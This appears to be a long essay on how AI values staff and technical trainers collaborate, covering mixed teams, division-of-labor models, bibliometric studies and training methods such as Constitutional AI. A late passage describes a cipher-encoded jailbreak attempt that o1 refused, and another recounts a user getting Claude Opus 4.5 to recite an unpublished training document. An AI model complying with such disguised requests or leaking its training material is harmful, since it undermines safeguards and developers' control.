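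Something like this happened in the health projects, where technical colleagues often wanted the embedded researcher to act as an ethics board and judge whether their research was acceptable. This took time away from studying the product. Willem and colleagues recommend at least one full-time position for the whole project, but acknowledge that many projects cannot afford it. Commercial partners may also want to keep trade secrets from the researcher studying their work. A researcher who shares an office with a team for years and depends on it for access may become reluctant to tell the team that its product is bad. Willem and colleagues describe their own projects and have no comparison group without an ethicist, so their account is better evidence that the method is workable than that it improves the product.

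### One mixed team

One of the seven projects, METHAD, went further. Two software engineers, an ethicist and a doctor built an algorithm to advise on moral dilemmas in hospitals. Together they chose the moral framework, worked out which variables mattered and trained the model on clinical cases. They thought it wrong to judge a treatment only by the years of life it might add, so the algorithm also had to account for the quality of life afterward. An ethicist outside the team might never have noticed if the input form had no field for it.

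Members of a mixed team share drafts, data and code, so there is no formal handover to go wrong. They or their leader can settle disagreements quickly, but people elsewhere in the company may never learn about them.

The main danger is that the team adopts the larger profession's idea of what counts as evidence. Many of the people Deng and colleagues interviewed quantified fairness because engineers responded to numbers. One product manager scored work from 1 to 10 and explained, "Engineers, they just don't like low scores". Another said that numbers made it much easier to talk to data scientists but lost a lot of the nuance. Engineers training a chatbot would pay attention to a sycophancy rate but might overlook a philosopher's worry that the model had patronized the investor. These interviews covered collaboration between roles in general, but the pressure is presumably worse for a lone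 philosopher who works with ten engineers every day.

Small mixed teams are also hard to scale. The METHAD team had four people and one kind of decision to model, while an AGI developer's product has to handle almost any request. A company could build many such teams, but it would then have to keep them from reaching different answers to the same moral question.

### Separate teams with go-betweens

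Each group can keep its own methods and manager while a few go-betweens translate, carrying examples, definitions and questions between the groups, usually before either has a finished result. One product manager in the Deng study turned regular staff meetings into joint evaluations, where the whole team looked at the model's false positives and false negatives and agreed on what they meant for the product. A designer at another company sketched how people's different measures were connected as they talked, and reported that the people then started to use similar terms and collaborate.

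Go-betweens seldom have authority over either team. If the teams disagree, a manager above both has to decide, and until then each team will probably carry on as planned. Some go-betweens therefore borrow authority from elsewhere. After one data scientist's company repeatedly rejected a set of fairness checklists, the data scientist's team added the questions to a privacy form that every product team already had to complete before a launch. This worked, and people from other teams began to ask how they could help. But the data scientist doubted it could last, and wanted senior leaders to put more resources into fairness itself.

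The job is also easy to overlook. Most of these companies did not count fairness work in annual reviews, so it fell to a few motivated people. An engineer at a small start-up wrote a crash course for colleagues in their spare time. It became standard material for new employees and sometimes needed several major revisions in a week. When a designer scheduled another workshop, a data scientist asked whether they hadn't already got the answer from the last one. If people like these leave, the teams may lose their link. Deng and colleagues recruited people who already worked on fairness, and many who first showed interest never took part. The study is therefore a good guide to what the job demands, but less reliable on how often it changes a product.

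### What a better handover is worth

An example with invented numbers shows why a company might pay for coordination between the two groups. Suppose a new model behaves well only if the company chooses the right values (probability 0.6), the training method works (0.7), and the handover between the groups succeeds (0.8). If the three are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336, or about one in three, even though each step alone is more likely than not to succeed.

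| Change | Right values reach the model | Wrong values reach the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.336 | 0.224 |
| Handover improves from 0.8 to 0.95 | 0.399 | 0.266 |
| Training improves from 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.384 | 0.256 |
| Choice of values improves from 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.392 | 0.168 |
| A second team also attempts the training | 0.437 | 0.291 |

Improving the handover helps more than improving the training here only because the example raises the handover by 15 points and the training by 10. If the handover also rose by 10 points, to 0.9, the total would be 0.378, slightly less than better training achieves. For equal improvements, a company gains most by working on its weakest stage, which here is the choice of values. The argument for spending money on handovers is therefore mostly about price, since hiring someone to turn findings into rubrics may be much cheaper than inventing a better way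 to train.

The right-hand column is more worrying because good training and good handovers also pass on mistaken values more reliably. Only a better choice of values lowers the numbers in that column.

Multiplying the three probabilities assumes that success at one step is unrelated to success at another, which is unlikely. Subtle values may be right more often but also harder to train. If training worked only 60% of the time when the values were right, the total would fall to 0.288. The total could rise if the values team asked the trainers first and avoided values nobody could instill. Without any assumption about how the steps are related, the same three numbers allow a total anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6. Contact between the groups could therefore matter much more than the handover figure alone suggests, because it can change how success at the other two steps is related.

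In the last row of the table, two teams attempt the training independently, each with a 0.7 chance of success, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. This raises the total to 0.437, higher than any other change in the table does. Duplication helps because one success is enough, provided the company can tell which team succeeded. Philosophers of science have used situations like this to argue for keeping researchers apart.

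### The case for keeping groups apart

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) describes chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or they can guess and build toy models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give any one chemist the better chance, so every chemist, being rational, uses X-rays, and the problem remains unsolved. The community would have done better to put some people on the less promising method.

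Kitcher makes this precise by supposing that each method has a maximum chance of success, p, which it approaches as more people work on it. In one version, n workers give a method the chance p(1 − e^(−kn)), where k measures how quickly the method responds to extra workers. If only one of the two methods can succeed, the community should choose the split that makes the sum of their chances as large as possible. With N chemists in all, the best number to put on the better method is

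n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose, again with invented figures, that there are 20 chemists, k is 0.2, and the two methods have maximum chances of 0.5 and 0.3. The formula puts about 11 chemists on the better method and 9 on the worse one. Their chance of finding the structure is then 0.70, compared with 0.49 if all 20 use the better method.

Kitcher relies on ambition to spread researchers across methods. A chemist who wants the prize has a reason to leave a crowded method for one with fewer competitors, so selfish chemists can end up better distributed than high-minded ones. In a large community, one chemist who switches methods alone may achieve nothing, but a laboratory director who switches can bring the whole laboratory along.

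In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman describes how limiting what researchers hear from each other can keep them on different paths. In his example, four medical researchers know how well an old treatment works but are unsure about a new one. They put the chance that the new one is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each uses the treatment they favor, so only the last two try the new one. Suppose it is better, but by bad luck both trials go slightly against it. If all four share their results, every estimate falls below 50%, nobody tries the new treatment again, and the group never discovers its mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about the other trial, her estimate would have fallen only to about 56%, and she would have kept using the new treatment.

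Zollman then simulated larger groups, running each arrangement 10,000 times. In a "cycle", each researcher hears only from two neighbors. In a "wheel", one member also exchanges results with everyone. In a "complete" network, everyone hears everything. The cycle found the better treatment most often, followed by the wheel. The complete network was the least reliable but by far the fastest. Sparse networks limited the spread of both misleading and accurate results. For a group that cares only about accuracy, Zollman advises limiting information "without making the network disconnected", so the advice does not extend to two groups with no contact at all.

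*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model under many more conditions and found that the benefit of sparse contact mostly disappears. Zollman had given the old treatment a success rate of 50% and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. In groups of 100, with Zollman's original success rates, the cycle was right every time and the complete network 99.12% of the time, but the cycle took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the complete network.

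Less contact therefore helps only when there are few researchers, each round produces little data, and the options are almost equally good. Rosenstock and colleagues find it odd to respond to a shortage of evidence by sharing less of it. They would rather have some stubborn researchers who keep testing the unpopular option, or a rule about how much data people must collect before they drop it.

In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a later review of the field, Zollman (2025) accepts that the value of diversity depends on how hard the problem is. He also cites several laboratory experiments in which groups searching for a good solution sometimes did better with limited information. The effect seems real, but it is a narrow basis for organizing a company.

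### Do the models fit values and technical staff?

Kitcher's and Zollman's models mostly don't apply to values and technical staff. Kitcher's chemists and Zollman's doctors all work on the same question, and one success is enough for everybody, so Kitcher adds the two methods' chances of success. Values staff and technical staff do different parts of one job, so their chances multiply, and cutting contact between them brings the chance of a successful handover close to zero. *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (2025) gives the general condition for dividing labor, which is that people can profitably split a task into parts and recombine the results, a step that isn't needed when one chemist finds the structure of the molecule.

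Kitcher also assumes that everyone can recognize a correct answer, and Zollman's doctors can count how many patients recover. A developer can test, at least roughly, whether training has produced the behavior in the specification, but it has no comparable test of whether the specification contains the right values. If two philosophers work separately and disagree, the company can choose between their answers but has no way to tell which is right.

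The models apply better within each group. Technical teams with rival methods for reducing sycophancy might do better if they don't share findings too early, and so might two values teams if one is trying a survey and the other a citizens' assembly. There is also a case for having values staff judge an AI model's answers before they hear what the trainers think, so the two assessments stay independent.

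One situation between the groups does resemble Zollman's. Suppose the values staff want the model to consider people outside the conversation, such as the investor's wife, and the first training run fails. If they hear about it at once, they may drop the idea as untrainable, and nobody will find out that the run was unlucky. Keeping the groups apart would prevent this, but they would lose everything else they need from each other. They would lose less by following Rosenstock and colleagues and agreeing in advance how many attempts have to fail before anyone gives up on a value.

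### Sharing between companies

The argument for separation is stronger between companies, because rival developers are attempting the same task. There are only a few of them, and the differences between two reasonable specifications may be hard to measure. Rosenstock and colleagues found that isolation can help under these conditions. If every company adopted the same specification early, they would all share its mistakes. But companies that share nothing will repeat each other's work and probably each other's errors.

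People have hoped for more sharing for some time. In the Future of Life Institute's *Research Culture Principle* (2017), Martina Kunz pointed to the newly formed Partnership on AI and its goal to "develop and share best practices". Shahar Avin thought open publication was becoming a norm that put pressure on more secretive companies.

In *Ethics Nexus*, a white paper proposing a charity to coordinate research between companies, Albert (2025) is less optimistic about what the companies publish. Albert cites a finding that only 11% of AI safety articles in 2023 had authors from private companies, and attributes much of the shortfall to competition. The figure alone doesn't show that competition is the cause, since many safety researchers work outside private companies.

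Despite its name, the Ethics Nexus charity would deal mainly with technical safety research. Members would file their work at one of four levels of access, from public to "Protected", which the charity would usually reserve for the leading AI companies. The charity could restrict a dangerous paper further, but would need the author's consent to make any paper more widely available. A company could keep a result to itself for 6 to 18 months before sharing it more widely, and could contribute anonymously. Members that took research without contributing any could lose a level of access or their membership.

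Albert also rates kinds of research by how much they would reveal to a competitor. Ethical frameworks rate low, and the white paper expects companies to publish them openly. Particular ways of implementing alignment rate high, as does scalable oversight, which means supervising systems whose work is too difficult or extensive for people to check directly. These ratings seem plausible, but they imply that companies could publish most of their values research now, without a new institution. To use an ethical framework, another company would need the rubrics, the training examples and a record of which wording failed. Much of that would probably fall into the category that Albert expects companies to guard, so companies might share very little about their handovers even if they publish their values quite freely.

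The delay of 6 to 18 months is a concession to commercial interests, but it could also give each company time to make its own attempt before seeing the others' results. That would preserve some of the variety Kitcher and Zollman want without isolating the companies permanently.

It is unclear whether companies would join. Albert planned for five employees in the first year and five to ten member organizations at the lower levels, with leading AI companies joining by the third year. An article in Lawfare on collaboration between these companies warns that the incentive to ship products quickly may override their investment in safety research, and a company under that pressure has little time to prepare its findings for rivals. Competition law could also be an obstacle, because if companies agreed to hold back products until they met a shared standard, a regulator might see an illegal restriction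 of output. Publishing an ethical framework that anyone can use carries much less of that legal risk.

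## What publication records show about contact between the two groups

Companies and universities publish thousands of papers a year, though companies may keep their best work from rivals. Several researchers have used these papers to count how often people in AI ethics and AI safety write together, discuss each other's ideas or appear at the same conferences. The counts cover far more people than anyone could interview, but they all depend on sorting papers into fields, and many researchers don't fit neatly into one.

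### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap!*, released in December 2025, maps collaboration between AI safety and AI ethics. They started with about 102,000 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at twelve venues, including NeurIPS, a large general machine learning conference, and the two ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES. A keyword search reduced these to 11,831. In a test on 225 papers they had labeled by hand, the search found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but it also let in many that belonged to neither field. They therefore used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify each paper's main contribution as safety, ethics or neither, based on its title and abstract. This left 6,442 papers. Two people checked 120 of the model's classifications, which matched one person's judgment on 109 papers and the other's on 113.

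Roytburg and Miller then linked any two authors who had written a paper together. In the resulting network, 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field. If two groups of equal size mixed at random, the figure would be about half.

They also measured how far apart people are in the co-authorship network. Co-authors are one step apart, and two people who share a co-author but haven't written together are two steps apart. Five or fewer steps connect 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author. If the field labels in the same network were assigned at random, that figure would be 21.5%.

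The separation is real, but by this second measure it is modest. Within five steps, 23.6% of pairs of safety authors are connected, compared with only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors. Two ethics authors are slightly less likely to be connected within five steps than an ethics author and a safety author. Ethics authors seem to be scattered among many small groups, so they may be far from safety authors partly because they are far from everyone, including each other. At seven steps, the gap between pairs within a field and pairs across fields is no longer statistically significant.

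Among authors with at least two papers, 51% count as mixed, meaning they do not belong to a single field. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two groups are completely separate, and it is encouraging for a company that wants to hire go-betweens. However, an author with only two papers would presumably count as mixed with one of each kind, or with two of the same kind if one were mislabeled.

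The labels for safety papers are the weakest part of the study. Roytburg and Miller defined safety broadly, as the technical challenge of making AI systems robust, reliable and well behaved. Silva later classified papers from many of the same conferences in *Whose Safety?* (2026) and compared the results for 4,317 papers in both datasets. Silva's method put 81.1% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers in ethics, but only 27.3% of their safety papers in safety. It placed most of the other safety papers under general machine learning or the reliability of ordinary models.

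Silva used a narrower definition, limited to highly capable systems and severe risks, so the two studies could both be right despite the mismatch. But many of the "safety" authors in the network probably work on problems such as image classifiers that fail on unusual pictures. A developer can therefore learn little about its own alignment team from how often these authors write with ethicists.

### Do a few people carry the contact?

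Roytburg and Miller also argue that exchange between the fields is "critically dependent on a few central individuals". They looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author, then counted how often each person appeared in these chains. The best-connected 1% of authors appear in 58.0% of them.

Some concentration is normal in any network where a few people have a great many co-authors, so Roytburg and Miller ran two comparisons. In one, they kept every collaboration but shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels. In the other, they kept each author's number of collaborators but randomized who those collaborators were.

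| Share of shortest paths carried by | Real network | Labels shuffled | Collaborators changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5%, after removing the 200 best-connected authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

Shuffling the labels removes the divide between ethics and safety, yet the top 1% still carry 52.9% of the paths. Most of the concentration therefore reflects how these researchers collaborate in general. Only about five percentage points are specific to ethics and safety, a small but statistically significant difference.

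The evidence for fragility is weaker still. Roytburg and Miller report that the paths controlled by the top 1% vanish once they remove 100 authors, and that connections break down much faster than in the comparison networks. But those paths also vanish in both comparison networks. As they removed 200 authors, the share carried by the top 5% fell by about 37 points in the real network, slightly less than the 39 points with shuffled labels and well below the 59 with changed collaborators.

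Prolific co-authors matter for contact between the two groups. When Roytburg and Miller removed the best-connected authors, the proportion of collaborations within one field rose from 83.1% to 90.7%. But an author who links many researchers through joint papers does not necessarily carry ideas between them. A professor who signs forty papers a year may connect a philosopher to an engineer without explaining either's work to the other. Publication records can also miss contact, since someone who explains a specification every week to the people who train the model may have no joint papers at all.

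### Four ways of treating the other field

Co-authorship reveals nothing about what the papers contain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at the contents, using the 3,555 papers already described. The ethics papers came from FAccT and AIES. The safety papers came from an earlier survey and from the publications of 35 organizations and various individual researchers. For the revised version of October 2026, they had a language model give each paper two scores from 1 to 4. Engagement is how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions, or the tension between the fields. Integration is how far it brings the two fields' concerns together in one frame. High and low scores combine to give four modes:

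| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Typical conduct | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | Leaves the other field's positions alone | 3,392 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | Acknowledges both sets of concerns but avoids the disagreements | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | Sets out the disagreements and looks for problems to work on together | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | Mainly tries to discredit the other field | 32 |

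The disengaged papers make up 95.4% of the total. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as refusing to engage or withdrawing from engagement, which seems too strong for most of these papers. Someone who writes about the circuits inside a language model without discussing ethics, or about facial recognition without discussing loss of control, has written about a different subject rather than refused to engage.

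Under the scoring instructions, an ethics paper about alignment, or about training a model on human ratings, gets the lowest engagement score unless it addresses the positions of AI safety as a field. A technical paper that combines a fairness measure with a method for making models robust gets a low integration score unless it treats these as the concerns of two fields and connects them. If a philosopher published a tested rubric for encouraging the restaurant investor without misleading him, a training team could use it immediately, but the study would probably count it as disengaged. The 95.4% is good evidence that papers rarely discuss the other field, but a poor estimate of how often one field produces work the other can use.

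The few papers that engage with the other group are split unevenly between the two collections. Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 come from the ethics collection, while 38 of the 59 bridging papers come from the safety collection. This agrees with Häggström's impression that calls for the other side to be quiet come mostly from AI ethics. The split may also reflect where the papers were published, since FAccT and AIES welcome critical essays and companies usually do not publish them on their research pages.

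Open disagreement was rare even among these papers. The model recorded 1,254 positions that they took on particular risks and remedies. In 71% of cases the paper accepted that the risk was serious or supported the remedy, in 26% it did so with conditions, and in 1.4% it argued against. People tend to write about risks they believe in, so this probably overstates how much the fields agree. Still, it suggests that mutual hostility is not the main reason the two fields have so little contact in print.

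### The criticism of a clean division

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh criticize coexistence. Their example is a collaboration that divides the work as "you handle fairness, we handle alignment" without asking how the two parts interact. They think this gives an appearance of unity while duplicated work and neglected questions persist. It also lets people use the other field's language as cover without changing what they do.

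A company whose values staff hand over a specification and never hear from the trainers again would be a good example of this. But the criticism is an argument that the study's counts do not test. The study measures how papers treat the other field, not whether bridging the fields leads to better-behaved models. The criticism also does not weaken the narrower argument for keeping groups apart while they make independent attempts at the same problem.

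Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that the two fields meet most directly in value alignment, which each regards as its own topic. Papers that engage with the other field focus more on which values AI should serve and how to govern it, and less on engineering. In the three rarer modes, 42% to 50% of papers discuss discrimination and related harms as a risk, compared with 35% of disengaged papers. But 18% to 25% of papers in those modes cover ways of making systems fairer, compared with 30% of disengaged papers.

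The individual differences are not statistically significant, but they point the same way in all three modes. If the pattern is real, people from the two fields discuss problems with each other but work on solutions separately. This separation matters to a developer because training can still distort a value that everyone has agreed on.

### How good are the labels?

To check the model's scores, a human reader also scored 272 papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report the agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, and rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the authors read the model's reasons.

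The rise may reflect better scoring, because the model had the full text of each paper and had to quote passages in support of its scores, and those passages may have shown people things they had missed. But people also tend to go along with a confident explanation, and once they had read the model's reasons, the two sets of judgments were no longer independent. The first pair of scores is therefore the better guide to how clear the categories are, and by that measure they are fairly blurry.

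Classification errors matter much more for the small categories than for the large one. If the model was wrong about just 2% of the papers it marked as disengaged, about 68 more papers would belong to the other three modes, which is more than all the bridging papers it found. The disengaged share would fall only to about 93.5%. The counts are therefore reliable enough to show that serious engagement is rare, but not that coexistence is more common than bridging.

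A measure that does not depend on these scores suggests that the fields are growing closer. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the language of titles and abstracts and found that the two collections have become more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have come to resemble the typical ethics paper. They warn that this may be partly due to AI writing tools, which make all scientific writing sound more similar.

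### The same conferences, different subjects

Silva's count is later and larger, covering 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of that year's papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. In 2025 it overtook the number of ethics papers, which was 1,213. Silva mainly argues that AI safety ignores harm to Black people, but the data are also relevant to whether researchers in the two fields are likely to come across each other's work.

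Only 63 of 2,182 safety papers appeared at ethics conferences. By contrast, 65.8% of ethics papers appeared at general conferences on machine learning or language processing, as did nearly all the safety papers. An alignment researcher who goes only to NeurIPS could therefore see plenty of ethics research.

Almost half of the ethics papers at the general conferences NeurIPS and ICML are about privacy. Papers on governance, accountability and public participation appear mostly at the ethics conferences, so someone looking for ways to find out what the public thinks a chatbot should say would have to look there.

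Safety and ethics papers also use different methods. About 94% of safety papers rely on automated measurements, and only 1.1% report studies of people, compared with 10.5% of ethics papers. Judging by these conferences, few in AI safety took up Irving and Askell's call for experiments on human judges, although some of that work may have appeared in psychology journals, which Silva did not count.

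Only 8.8% of safety papers use the vocabulary of ethics, such as bias, fairness or affected groups. The figure is low partly because Silva's definitions place most research on social bias in language models under ethics, so the remaining safety papers are bound to mention bias less often. Silva acknowledges that the definitions decide some of the results in advance, and therefore also examined how papers described racial harm regardless of field. Of the 254 papers focused on race, only 3 described the harm in terms of safety.

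Some of those papers would be useful to a technical team. They found that filters for toxic language, and in one case alignment training, harmed certain groups of users, especially speakers of African American English. The papers presented this as ethics research. Engineers who build such filters need the result more than almost anyone, but they may never search for it under that heading. Silva's data don't show whether engineers read these papers anyway.

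### Joint benchmarks, venues and problems

Both studies of the divide end with proposals. Roytburg and Miller want the fields to share benchmarks, conferences and methods. One suggested benchmark would require a model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safeguards, while treating different groups of people fairly. They want conferences to hold joint sessions that require technical researchers and social scientists to write together and that use reviewers from both fields. They suggest that ethics researchers use tools for reading a model's internals when they audit it for bias, and that safety researchers use participatory methods to decide what they mean by "human values".

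The benchmark would be more useful if it tested cases where improving one score damages another. If a model gets separate scores for resisting jailbreaks and for fairness, two teams can work on them without speaking to each other, which is coexistence again. For the restaurant investor, a joint test might measure both whether he understood the risk to his savings and whether he felt lectured. A team could easily improve one result at the expense of the other, so the people responsible for each would have to negotiate.

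The proposed conferences could still keep the two fields apart. Both studies describe the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI favorably. It is a recent organization whose conference is meant to bring the fields together, but Roytburg and Miller observe that its call for papers put safety and ethics into separate tracks. Requiring joint authorship might help, but it could also lead researchers to add, just before submission, a philosopher who contributed little.

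Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend starting with shared problems and letting closer communities follow. They identify five areas where the fields have something to offer each other:

- what a test of an AI system can and cannot establish
- how safeguards from one field interfere with those from the other
- who should control openly released models, and how to keep them secure
- what happens when many AI systems interact
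- how public oversight could restrain competition between developers

About three quarters of the engaged papers from each field discuss what counts as evidence of safety. Ethics researchers point out that a test can measure what a model does but not how it affects the person using it. Safety researchers have found that a probe meant to detect whether a model considers a sentence true may be detecting something simpler, such as the word "not". Both groups warn against trusting a number before knowing what it measures. People who write rubrics for sycophancy could use both warnings.

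Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite Weidinger and colleagues, who noted in a 2021 paper that safeguards for reducing toxic speech can bias a model against marginalized groups. Silva's examples describe the same problem. A systematic study would list the safeguards a developer uses, test them in combination and record who is worse off. It would need a technical team to run the tests and people with knowledge of the affected groups to judge what counts as being worse off.

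Only six of the engaged papers discuss many interacting systems, the fewest for any topic. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also ask whether joint doctoral programs and shared peer review standards would produce more people who know both fields well. That might be the most useful proposal for a company in the long run. Its staff can already talk to each other without a new conference, but it cannot easily hire people who know both fields if universities do not train them.

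### What companies choose to publish

None of these counts separates the AGI developers from everyone else. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and identified 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They divided credit for each paper among institutions in proportion to how many of its authors worked at each.

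The companies concentrate their research on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Strauss and colleagues conclude that only academics now address ethics and bias in generative AI. Companies and universities both publish little on the risks of models in use. Papers on persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, and similar subjects make up about 4% of the companies' output and 6% of the universities'. A search for terms such as sycophancy, persuasion, addictive features and reward hacking (a model scoring well without doing the task) found the equivalent of 6 company papers and 16 academic ones in more than five years.

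These results cannot show that companies have stopped doing values work, because each paper could have only one label. Several papers on sycophancy were reasonably labeled as alignment, but they are also about what it means to treat a user well. This kind of classification cannot detect papers that combine values and technical work.

Strauss and colleagues also excluded system cards, which describe how developers tested a new model. Their data end in March 2025, before Anthropic examined how Claude answers requests for personal guidance and before OpenAI published its tests of compliance with the Model Spec. Both are clearly values work, but a search of academic papers might well have missed them even if they had appeared earlier.

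Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly little co-authorship between the companies and the universities. They also note that academics constantly move to company laboratories and back, so knowledge may spread through these moves even without joint papers.

Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on commercial incentives and a belief that the greatest danger comes from the model itself rather than from how people use it. Both explanations are plausible. A company has an obvious reason not to publish evidence that its product manipulates people. But paper counts cannot show whether a company never studied a problem or studied it and withheld the findings. Google DeepMind's paper output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that the company may be publishing less for competitive reasons.

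### Work that never becomes a paper

Publication records miss some joint work. Claude's constitution, for example, is one of the most consequential collaborations between philosophers and technical researchers, but it isn't counted as a joint publication because it is a company document rather than a conference paper.

Much technical alignment work is also missing from the conference counts. In six years of papers from ten conferences, Silva found only 14 on scheming and deception by AI models and 2 on control, meaning research on keeping a system safe even if it is trying to cause harm. Developers take both subjects seriously, but much of the work appears outside conferences. Conference counts may therefore describe university research on AI safety better than research by the people who train Claude or GPT. For this reason, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included many preprints and company papers,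 though they left out blog posts.

There is little published research from inside companies on how they handle these questions. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviewed 161 empirical papers on the subject. Academics took part in 87% of them, and people from industry in only about 20%. Most of the research relied on talking to practitioners, and few researchers watched them work or ran experiments. Outsiders therefore know more about what staff remember and are willing to say than about what happened when, for example, a team met and changed a rubric.

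Publications are especially weak evidence of influence. An ethicist's comment in a design review might change how a model talks to millions of people without ever appearing in a public record, and a widely cited joint paper might have no effect. Long author lists can also exaggerate contact. When dozens of people from several institutions sign a paper, a co-authorship network links all of them to each other, including a policy researcher and an engineer who have never spoken.

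## Experiments that carry chosen values into a trained model and test the result

To test whether a value that one group writes down ends up in a model that another group trains, a developer can train copies of one model on different texts and compare how they behave. This is a better and more direct test than counting papers. Anthropic and OpenAI have run several such experiments. In most of them, staff had to settle questions about values at steps that look purely technical.

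### From a written principle to a reward signal

Before 2022, developers taught models values mostly through examples. Crowdworkers compared tens of thousands of pairs of answers, and training pushed the model toward the kind they preferred. Nobody could read that many comparisons and say which values they added up to. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the human comparisons about harm with roughly ten written principles, which they called a constitution. Their method, developed at Anthropic, has five steps:

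1. Researchers take a model that has learned only to be helpful and give it prompts that crowdworkers wrote to provoke bad behavior. When a user wants to break into a neighbor's wifi, the model recommends an app.
2. The model criticizes its own answer in light of one principle and rewrites it. It does this several times, with a principle drawn at random each time.
3. The researchers fine-tune a second model on the final rewrites, which means continuing its training on this smaller set of examples.
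4. The second model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a model picks the one that better fits a given principle.
5. The researchers combine these choices with human judgments of helpfulness and use them to train a preference model, which gives any answer a score. That score is the reward signal for a last round of reinforcement learning.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human labels of harm, partly because of the instructions they received. In Anthropic's earlier work, raters had rewarded evasive answers to harmful questions, and the model had learned to stay evasive for the rest of a conversation. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that explains its refusals, so they told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The rating instructions thus brought a reasonable view about how to treat people into the experiment.

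Bai and colleagues chose the principles in a "fairly ad hoc and iterative way" and thought that a wider group should rewrite them. The model applies principles one at a time, so a constitution with separate lines for supportiveness and honesty might reward encouraging the restaurant investor in one comparison and warning him in the next. The final balance would depend on how often each line came up, not on anyone's decision.

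A model trained this way learns from answers and choices, not from the text of the principles. *Deliberative alignment* (OpenAI, 2024) describes a method that teaches the model the text as well. Staff start with a reasoning model (one that writes out its thinking before it answers) that has had no safety training. They add the relevant part of the company's safety policy to the start of a conversation, and the model reasons about the policy and replies. A second model, which is also given the policy, filters out poor replies. Staff then delete the policy text and fine-tune the model on the remaining conversations, including the reasoning and replies, so that it learns to recall the policy without being shown it. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards the model for reasoning well, again using a grader with access to the policy.

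In OpenAI's example, a user asked how to take untraceable payments for a porn site so that the police could not find him. He encoded the request in a simple cipher and told the model not to print the decoded version. The o1 model decoded the message in its reasoning, went through the policy on helping people break the law, and refused. In OpenAI's tests, o1 was better than GPT-4o both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones that sounded dangerous.

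### How Anthropic uses its constitution

Anthropic's first constitutions were lists of separate principles. The one it published in January 2026 explains at length what the company wants and why. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, staff use it at several stages of training. Claude uses it to produce much of the training material: documents that help a model learn the constitution, conversations in which it might matter, answers that fit it, and rankings of possible answers.

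| Method | What trainers do with the text | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI, 2022 | Have a model criticize, rewrite and compare answers under single principles | The rewritten answers and a score |
| Deliberative alignment, 2024 | Show a model the policy while it reasons, then remove the policy | Reasoning that refers to the policy, and a score |
| Claude's constitution, 2026 | Have Claude generate documents, conversations, answers and rankings from it | All of these, including material about the constitution itself |

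Models can learn to recite much of such a text, though they may still not act on it. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its own values that was not in its instructions. Amanda Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used the document in training. It was an early form of the constitution, whose published version is over 35,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long.

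Someone could write ten principles for the 2022 method and leave the training to others, but the newer methods make such a handover harder. Anthropic says that its constitution has to work as "a statement of abstract ideals and a useful artifact for training". Its writers therefore need some idea of what a model will generate from each passage, because an aside that a human reader would skip might turn into thousands of training documents.

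### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Bai and colleagues hoped that a wider group of people would write the principles, and this hope led to an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that works on public input into technology. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) said they believed their language model was the first to learn from principles supplied by the public.

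Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults who were representative by age, gender, income and region. They could not balance the sample by race because the survey company did not track it. They screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot that included such people had produced poor data. They assumed that the screening would not bias the sample much, which seems optimistic, since a March 2023 survey had found that only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT.

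The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on each other's statements. They could agree, disagree or pass, and had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and irrelevant suggestions, which left 275 statements.

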